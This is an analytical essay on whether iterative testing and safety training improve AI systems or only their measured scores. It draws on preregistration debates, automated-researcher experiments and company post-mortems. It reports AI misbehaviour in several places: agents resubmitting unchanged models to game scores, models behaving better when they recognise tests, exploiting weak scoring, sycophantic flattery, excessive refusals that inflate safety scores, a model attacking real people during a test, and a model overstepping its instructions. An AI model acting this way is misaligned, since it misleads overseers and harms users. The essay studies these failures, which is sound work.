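Researchers who preregister a study write down and date their question, methods and analysis before they collect data. Simmons and colleagues had originally asked researchers only to disclose every measure, condition and exclusion. In a later essay, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) explained that they had come to prefer preregistration because readers can check a dated plan but have to take a later account on trust. They had also looked at 23 articles that cited their disclosure rules, and only four cited them for full disclosure. A minimum of 20 people per group was the most popular rule, although it was the least important.

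*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes preregistering studies that treat language models like participants in a psychology experiment. To show the need for this, Vaccaro tested whether models' estimates are pulled toward a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their results as evidence of a general pattern.

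Researchers who use Vaccaro's template register the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, and their rules for discarding unusable answers. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering. This is meant to stop them from trying many versions and registering only the one that worked. They could still lie, but they would be more likely to be caught if the raw outputs were public.

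Some researchers think that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost also makes it easier to try many versions without disclosing them. Rerunning a published experiment can expose a lucky result, but it repeats only the reported version and doesn't reveal unreported versions that gave a different answer.

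Evidence that preregistration works comes mainly from studies of people. Vaccaro cites research showing that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if preregistration reduced bias. But these differences could also arise because researchers who preregister choose different questions to study.

### Exploratory engineering

A developer can't specify the twentieth prompt before seeing how the first nineteen performed. Gelman and Loken have the same difficulty in their own work. They could never have formulated their most important hypotheses without first looking at their data, and they conclude that preregistration "cannot realistically be a general solution."

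They recommend it for a second stage, after free exploration. A developer could follow this advice by searching without restriction, freezing the winning candidate, and then writing down the final test, the metric and the smallest gain that would justify a release. The developer then scores the candidate once on fresh data and accepts the result. If the claim is that one method beats another, the plan should also state how much tuning each method will get. This plan doesn't restrict the search, but the developer has to obtain fresh data and resist testing again.

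Some plans can also allow for changes. Vaccaro suggests registering rules such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents open research problems, similarly revised its rules for a physics simulation. Agents may add finer steps to a planned range of settings after seeing the first results, but they may not remove settings to hide unfavorable results, and they must disclose any change.

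### Full logs

Logging every attempt is easier for developers than preregistration, because software can record the attempts as they happen. Such a log would have shown Arena's users how many variants Meta tried and how each scored.

A log can't fully correct a result, however. The American Statistical Association advised in 2016 that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing how many and which analyses the researchers ran. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but added that one also needs to know what the researchers would have done with different data. A human developer's log doesn't contain that information. For an AI agent, someone can estimate it by replaying the agent, as Gunsilius and colleagues did, if its developers have released what a replay requires. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research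 Agents*, surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run.

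## Whether repeated safety fixes remove unsafe behavior or only its measured signs

Suppose a company recorded fewer unsafe answers from its chatbot after every round of safety training. The chatbot may have become safer, or it may only have stopped giving the kinds of unsafe answer that reviewers notice. The find-and-fix model left out the second possibility because it assumed that the team notices every failure. AI safety researchers disagree about how much this matters, and experiments from 2026 partly support each side.

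### Errors that people overlook

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), gives the pessimistic view in the essay "Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails". Wentworth accepts that trial and error works in most technical fields, and expects humanity to survive human-level AI if it works there too. The danger is that people won't try to fix problems they can't see.

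Wentworth gives the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers may fix some bugs, but they also remove messages, so the program fails silently. The dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if developers keep whatever lowers the count, they will keep changes that hide errors along with changes that fix them.

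Wentworth sees the same flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Errors that raters catch become rarer, but errors they overlook can become more common. Training can also encourage answers that merely please raters, like those of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

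A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to detect. A model answers wrongly 10% of the time. Raters always catch the obvious half of these errors but catch the subtle half only 10% of the time, so they measure an error rate of 5.5%. If training removes all the obvious errors, the measured rate falls to 0.5% and the true rate to 5%. If training instead turns every obvious error into a subtle one, the measured rate falls to 1% and the true rate stays at 10%. The company would probably consider either result a success because both measured rates are far below 5.5%.

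Wentworth also describes problems that nobody thinks to look for. Someone might ask an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, find that it works, and publish the plans without asking whether the generator could be turned into a bomb. Asking another AI system what to check helps only if the person can judge the answer. Other problems take decades to appear, as the harm from leaded gasoline did.

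Organizations hide problems from themselves all the time. Wentworth argues that humanity has survived this because 20th-century organizations weren't capable enough to wipe it out. One commenter on the essay instead credited competition, since badly run companies and governments tend to collapse before they do that much harm.

### A question of degree

Another commenter objected that Wentworth treated trial and error as something that either works or fails. The commenter argued that training on human approval partly fixes problems and partly hides them, so it can make a system safer up to a point. It is unclear whether that would make the system safe enough.

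Wentworth replied that trial and error will almost certainly fail to align AI that has general human-level abilities. Wentworth added that if it can succeed, the repairs companies make for their customers anyway will almost certainly be enough. More safety research of the same kind would then matter only in the unlikely case that trial and error could work but those repairs were not enough. The commenter thought this case was much more likely than Wentworth did, partly because early research can expose specific failures in time for people to develop better methods.

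Much of this dispute is about what researchers should work on, which experiments on today's models can't settle. But researchers can measure how much of an improvement in a safety score carries over to situations outside the test. If very little does, Wentworth's description of the loop is right even for current models.

### Agents that ran the loop on safety benchmarks

The closest experimental test dates from August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents retrain small language models to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behavior. The work came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. For each kind of behavior, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated these steps:

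1. Read a survey of earlier research and the scores of the methods tried so far.
2. Describe a new training method in a short paper, before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to another AI model for approval.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. Receive its scores on three to five safety benchmarks and share them with the other agents.

The researchers converted each benchmark score into the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

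gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

where 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third therefore scores zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest one.

The table gives results for six of the ten behaviors, based on Chen and colleagues' figures. For the other four, the best method closed between 39% and 60% of the gap.

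| Unsafe behavior | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best | What the unseen benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 44 | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
| Deception under pressure | 163 | 82% | New reasons to deceive |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 151 | 79% | The model used software tools |
| Answering disguised harmful requests | 152 | 67% | A new family of disguises |
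| Seeking power | 162 | 41% | Other games from the same benchmark |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's belief) | 221 | 26% | Repeated pressure over several turns |

The researchers took precautions against gaming. The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to the data for the unseen benchmark. The code reviewer rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. A method was also disqualified if the retrained model was clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

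A later check of the agents' logs found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One such resubmission reached the top three for its behavior, but none of the 39 became a reported method.

### How much of the improvement carried over

In all ten cases, the top-scoring method for the behavior also beat the original model on the unseen benchmark. The researchers then took the leading method that did best on that benchmark and tested it in two more ways. They first ran a conversational audit, in which an AI model invents situations meant to provoke the behavior and a judge rates the worst thing the tested model does. The retrained models did better than the originals for almost every behavior, in audits of one, three and five turns. The researchers then tried models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the methods also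 worked.

These results favor the commenter over Wentworth, because training that only hid a behavior on a few benchmarks would be unlikely to reduce it in newly invented conversations and in larger models.

But the percentages in the table are too high. Chen and colleagues caution that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores biases the result upward. Their benchmarks averaged about 200 questions, and on a single benchmark of that size, the best of 150 equally good methods with independent errors could easily score 9 points too high. Combining several benchmarks reduces the error, as do real differences between methods. This bias doesn't explain the success on the unseen benchmarks, since nobody used those scores to pick the top-scoring methods. Nor does it explain the success in the audits, which played no part in any choice.

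For two behaviors, the researchers also audited methods from different parts of the ranking, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst).

| Model audited | Deception | Obeying hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One-tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method halfway up the ranking was about as safe in the audits as the winner. The agents' later gains may have been mostly luck, or specific to the benchmarks, which would fit Wentworth's argument. But four methods per behavior are too few to tell whether the improvement stopped or only slowed. The lowest-ranked deception method is clearer evidence for the argument. It slightly improved scores on every benchmark it was tested on, but made the model significantly more deceptive in conversation.

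### One benchmark at a time

The good results depended on the agents having to improve several benchmarks at once. When a team of agents was given only one benchmark for resistance to hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same behavior, the changes were −11.9% and 2.0%. The model had learned to resist that benchmark's attacks without becoming more resistant in general.

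In a larger version of this experiment, each of three eight-agent teams worked on a different benchmark of disguised harmful requests. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. Each team's winner was then scored on three measures the team hadn't optimized, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

These experiments show the same problem as Wentworth's example of the software executive. A company that repairs its model until one safety benchmark looks good may have improved the model's safety almost not at all outside that benchmark. Using varied benchmarks is a partial remedy, since agents that worked on three to five of them found methods that generalized. Chen and colleagues add that how well a method generalizes depends on which benchmark the agents use and is hard to predict.

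### Safer scores from a less useful model

A model can always lower its rate of harmful answers by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers expected this and rejected methods that lowered the rate this way. On one of the three benchmarks, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap on average, compared with 29% for the accepted ones. The worst model answered only 6% of harmless requests, below the required minimum of 58%.

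The same thing happened when twelve agents spent a week improving ten kinds of behavior at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, using audits as the score. The best accepted version scored 21.6, and the best rejected version scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved too many refusals. Without the check for excessive refusals, the loop would have kept a model that looked more than twice as safe, partly because it was less willing to help.

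The checks missed some losses. The winning method lowered the instruction-following score in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test had only 200 prompts, so it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one drop could be chance, but drops in all ten are harder to explain that way, even though several experiments started from the same model. In Commey's prompt experiment, too, a change that improved performance on one task worsened it on another.

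Adding a check for refusals worked because somebody had thought of the problem. The study could not test Wentworth's central case, a failure that nobody can see at the start, because the researchers chose models whose unsafe behavior already showed up on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark. They also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extended further training on other tasks.

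### Models that recognize tests

Safety scores are useful only if a model behaves in tests much as it does in use. A model that can tell tests from real use might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognize tests could appear harmless until after its release.

Models often recognize tests without mentioning it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests less often (72%) and disclosed this more often (11%). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports more generally that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are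 weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, for signs that the model recognized when it was being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of safety audits, and a judge scored how strongly that activity linked a belief about being tested to something the model did. The activity linked that belief to a concrete choice or action in 43% of transcripts, up from 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models, according to results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

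The 43% figure doesn't mean the model behaved better in those transcripts than it would have in use. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much safer or less safe recognizing a test made Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had concluded that the internal activity of another 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 5, could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behavior only modestly.

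*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, using a programming task that offers an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

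Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a set of such traps, and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%, so Fable 5.2 looked much more honest. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a trap. peralice tentatively concludes that it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The work took only a couple of days and the main comparison used one task, so it is weak evidence about how the model usually behaves. If the result holds up, it clearly shows a safety score improving much more than the behavior it was meant to measure.

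Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it.

### Tests can also make a model look worse

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the models less safe than they were.

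Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but explaining the test's purpose had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the explanation was correct. The gap was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model's belief about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

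Bad behavior in a test can also be real evidence even when the model thinks nothing is at stake. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behavior just because the model suspected it was in a simulation.

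Newer models did better, but nobody has established why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from models recognizing they were being tested.

### Selecting for good behavior in tests

Trial and error could make this problem worse without anyone intending it. Suppose candidate A acts unsafely in 10% of cases and never recognizes a test, so its measured rate is also 10%. Candidate B acts unsafely in 20% of cases, but it recognizes 60% of tests and behaves well in those, so its measured rate is 8%. A team that keeps the best-scoring candidate will choose B, even though B acts unsafely twice as often in use.

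This is an inference from how selection works, and none of these studies shows that it has happened. It could happen only if some candidates recognize tests better than others and recognizing a test makes them behave better. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that recognition often doesn't improve behavior. But if a model scores better when it correctly guesses what a test is for, selection could favor good guessers instead, and the score would still be a poor guide to behavior in real use.

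In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any version that showed more awareness of being tested than the original. Their judge looked for signs of this awareness in the audit conversations, so a model that recognized a test without showing it could have passed. The figures for Opus 4.6 suggest that such silent recognition is common. Hsu and Arnesen avoided this problem by comparing behavior in tests with behavior in real use, which doesn't require the model to show that it recognizes a test. OpenAI has started to track the difference between the two, but developers can measure it only for models already in use and for situations that occur in both settings.

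## Case reports from deployed systems

A few companies have described what happened after they released a model version that had done well in their tests. These accounts are the most direct evidence about trial and error in commercial products, but most are self-reported.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, combines the promising ones into one model, and evaluates that model before launch. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains how this process failed for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

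The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model did well in offline evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked with it before launch said it felt slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the good scores against the testers' unease and decided to launch the model.

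The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began a rollback that took about a day.

This account supports the explanation that the failure went unnoticed because it lay in untested regions. The A/B test did include ordinary conversations, but nobody measured how much the model flattered people in them. A thumbs-up counts the same whether an answer was useful or merely pleasing. The people who tried the update probably did like it, so luck isn't needed to explain the good results.

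### What employees added

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and ran A/B tests on those. A version called HH won these tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

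OpenAI's account doesn't mention these other candidates. HH's scores may therefore also have been somewhat inflated, but outsiders can't tell by how much, just as they couldn't for Meta's private variants on Chatbot Arena.

The two accounts also differ about the warning. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss that problem, apparently before the launch. If they are right, some people at the company had already found the failure, and the mistake was to trust the scores more than them.

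OpenAI described the version it rolled back to as more balanced. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was a March update that was also too sycophantic, and OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and make six other changes:

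- Treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good.
- Sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.
- Give more weight to hands-on testing.
- Improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Measure more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles for their behavior.
- Announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

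OpenAI had the sycophancy test in place by the time it released GPT-5 in August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's results, which were 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance before the April update, but it did not add a set of test cases for it until an October model update, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

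In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Deception was on the 2025 list of problems that could block a launch, so OpenAI now acts on at least some of those problems. This case doesn't show whether it would catch a kind of misbehavior it has no test for.

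### A prompt change at Anthropic

Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so the company added an instruction to its programming tool, Claude Code, that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, staff tested the change for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations they ran, and released it on April 16.

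Users had been complaining about Claude Code since March because of two earlier changes. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, this time using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the length limits had lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and on April 20 Anthropic removed the line that imposed them.

As OpenAI did with GPT-4o, Anthropic kept a change because its tests, which were too narrow, found nothing wrong. But the evidence that this line did harm is weaker. Anthropic was looking for a cause, tested several lines on several evaluations, and reported a 3% drop on one evaluation. A search like that can turn up such a drop by chance, though that is less likely when the drop appears in two models.

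One of the earlier changes shows a different way a good test result can mislead. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before it answers. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. The company thought this was a good trade, but users disagreed, and it reversed the change after about a month. The tests had measured both effects, but not how much users cared about each.

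Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to these instructions, for each model separately. It will also roll out changes more gradually when they might reduce quality.

### Fifteen versions of a chatbot at Meta

The best evidence that developers can notice and repair their own mistakes comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026). The paper describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The last eight came after the public launch in July 2024.

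Meta wanted to increase engagement, or how regularly and how much people used the characters. Engagement can't be used directly as a training signal, so the developers trained reward models to predict which of two replies people would prefer. They then trained the chatbot to score highly on these models, checked it offline, and ran a seven-day A/B test against the version in use. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement.

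The developers also tracked about a dozen other properties, including preachiness, repetitive phrases, emoji and false refusals, in which the chatbot turns down a harmless request. In conversations with internal testers, the rate of false refusals rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6, before the public launch. The developers saw the rise and corrected it, and by version 15 the rate was around 20%. In users' conversations, the rate fell from over 20% to under 5% over the project. Nie and colleagues conclude that the process corrects itself within a few versions if developers monitor it comprehensively.

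They also caught a misleading score. On users' conversations, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in the A/B test, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other barely changed. The developers concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model. The reward model's results on internal conversations had been a warning, since it preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time there. The developers now aim to keep the preference rate below 65% and treat a large gap between the two kinds of conversation as a danger sign. The next three versions did better, but the 65% limit is only a rule of thumb because it is based on one failure.

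These repairs all concern things that Meta measured, but the main metrics listed in the paper don't include sycophancy or users' dependence on the chatbot. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The developers counted this as an improvement, but more flattery could also have caused it. They knew about the danger, having noticed that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and they compared this with ChatGPT's problem. Partly for this reason, they decided not to train the chatbot directly to earn predicted thumbs-ups. That was probably wise, but it doesn't show how sycophantic version 15 was.

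Engagement could also rise because users are being harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. Either way, a developer who sees only that use has gone up can't tell whether users are better off.

One of Meta's failures closely resembles the hypothetical Swahili example. The chatbot answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. The reward model was biased toward English replies to these messages, so further training could have made the problem worse. The developers found the problem in real conversations, collected examples, and cut the failure rate from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set.

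### Automated research at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents ran Karpathy's version of the loop for Amazon's book recommendations. Over twelve weeks, the agents ran more than 220 experiments on two systems. System A places similar books near each other so that the store can recommend them, and System B sorts books into nested clusters. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on System A and less than an hour on System B.

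Four kinds of failure occurred in both systems, and a fifth only in System B.

| Failure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical faults | 18% of experiments | 37% in the worst run |
| Repeating experiments that had already failed | About 5 times | At least 6 times |
| Making small changes without progress | 5 or more experiments | 5 or more experiments |
| Ignoring what an experiment costs | Proposed a model that needed far more memory | Spent 10 experiments on one unproductive idea |
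| Fixation on one metric | Not applicable | No run met all three goals |

The repeated experiments show that a log doesn't help if nobody acts on it. System B's instructions stated that training for 100 passes through the data caused overfitting and that the agent should not try this again, but the agent tried it at least six times.

The agent fixated on System B's main score, which measures how similar the books within each cluster are. It raised this score by making more and smaller clusters, until many of the deepest ones contained a single book and were useless for browsing. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the clusters were usable, but none of the 15 runs met all three of their goals. Chandran and colleagues infer that the goals conflict. They may be right, but the agent often got stuck and repeated itself, so it could also have missed a solution.

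According to the paper, System A couldn't have this problem because it had only one metric. But the problem may have been possible, and nobody would have noticed it. The engineers discovered System B's fixation because they looked at other qualities of the clusters.

System A also had a large gap that its main score didn't measure. The version engineers had tuned by hand left out about 83% of the books because there were no records of customers buying them with other books. An agent noticed this during an unrelated experiment and, without being asked, designed a way to place those books using their text. It could do so only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data, but this is a rare documented case of the loop finding an untested region by itself.

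In the first of three checks on their results, Chandran and colleagues scored System A's best model on purchases from 11 different dates. They measured how often a customer's next purchase was among the six books nearest to the last one. The hand-tuned version had scored 3.79%. The agents' model scored 6.90% on its best date, 1.82 times as high, but averaged 6.18%, or 1.63 times. The paper's summary still gives the 1.82 figure, although nearly a quarter of that gain came from the choice of date.

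The second check was to prevent the agents from changing the code that scored them. This stops tampering, but System B's agent exploited its score without changing that code. The third check was to retest System B's early design choices on a larger dataset before building on them.

The comparison also favored the agents because they worked on System A for about ten weeks and ran over 150 experiments on System B, while engineers had spent four weeks tuning System A by hand and two or three days on System B. Amazon had only begun to test the results on customers, so it isn't yet known whether the higher scores lead to better recommendations.

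### How far case reports can be trusted

These accounts don't show how often trial and error misleads developers. A company where two of 100 changes went badly wrong would look the same from outside as one where 20 did, if each published two post-mortems. Companies also rarely write up changes that worked as the tests predicted. Meta's paper is more useful here because it covers every version in a series, but a team whose chatbot had failed would have been less likely to publish such a paper.

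Companies are also most likely to explain failures that the public has already noticed. OpenAI's users complained about flattery within days. Users and employees also noticed that its models kept mentioning goblins, a harmless habit that no evaluation had flagged. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one of the company's reward signals. Slightly worse medical advice might never have attracted enough attention for anyone to investigate.

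Causes are harder to establish than the order of events. OpenAI said only that its combined changes "may have played a part," and it didn't publish an experiment that removed them one at a time. Some warnings also look more reliable in hindsight than they were. OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to the testers who thought the update felt off, but it didn't report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. Without that figure, it's unclear whether their unease is a good reason to stop a launch.
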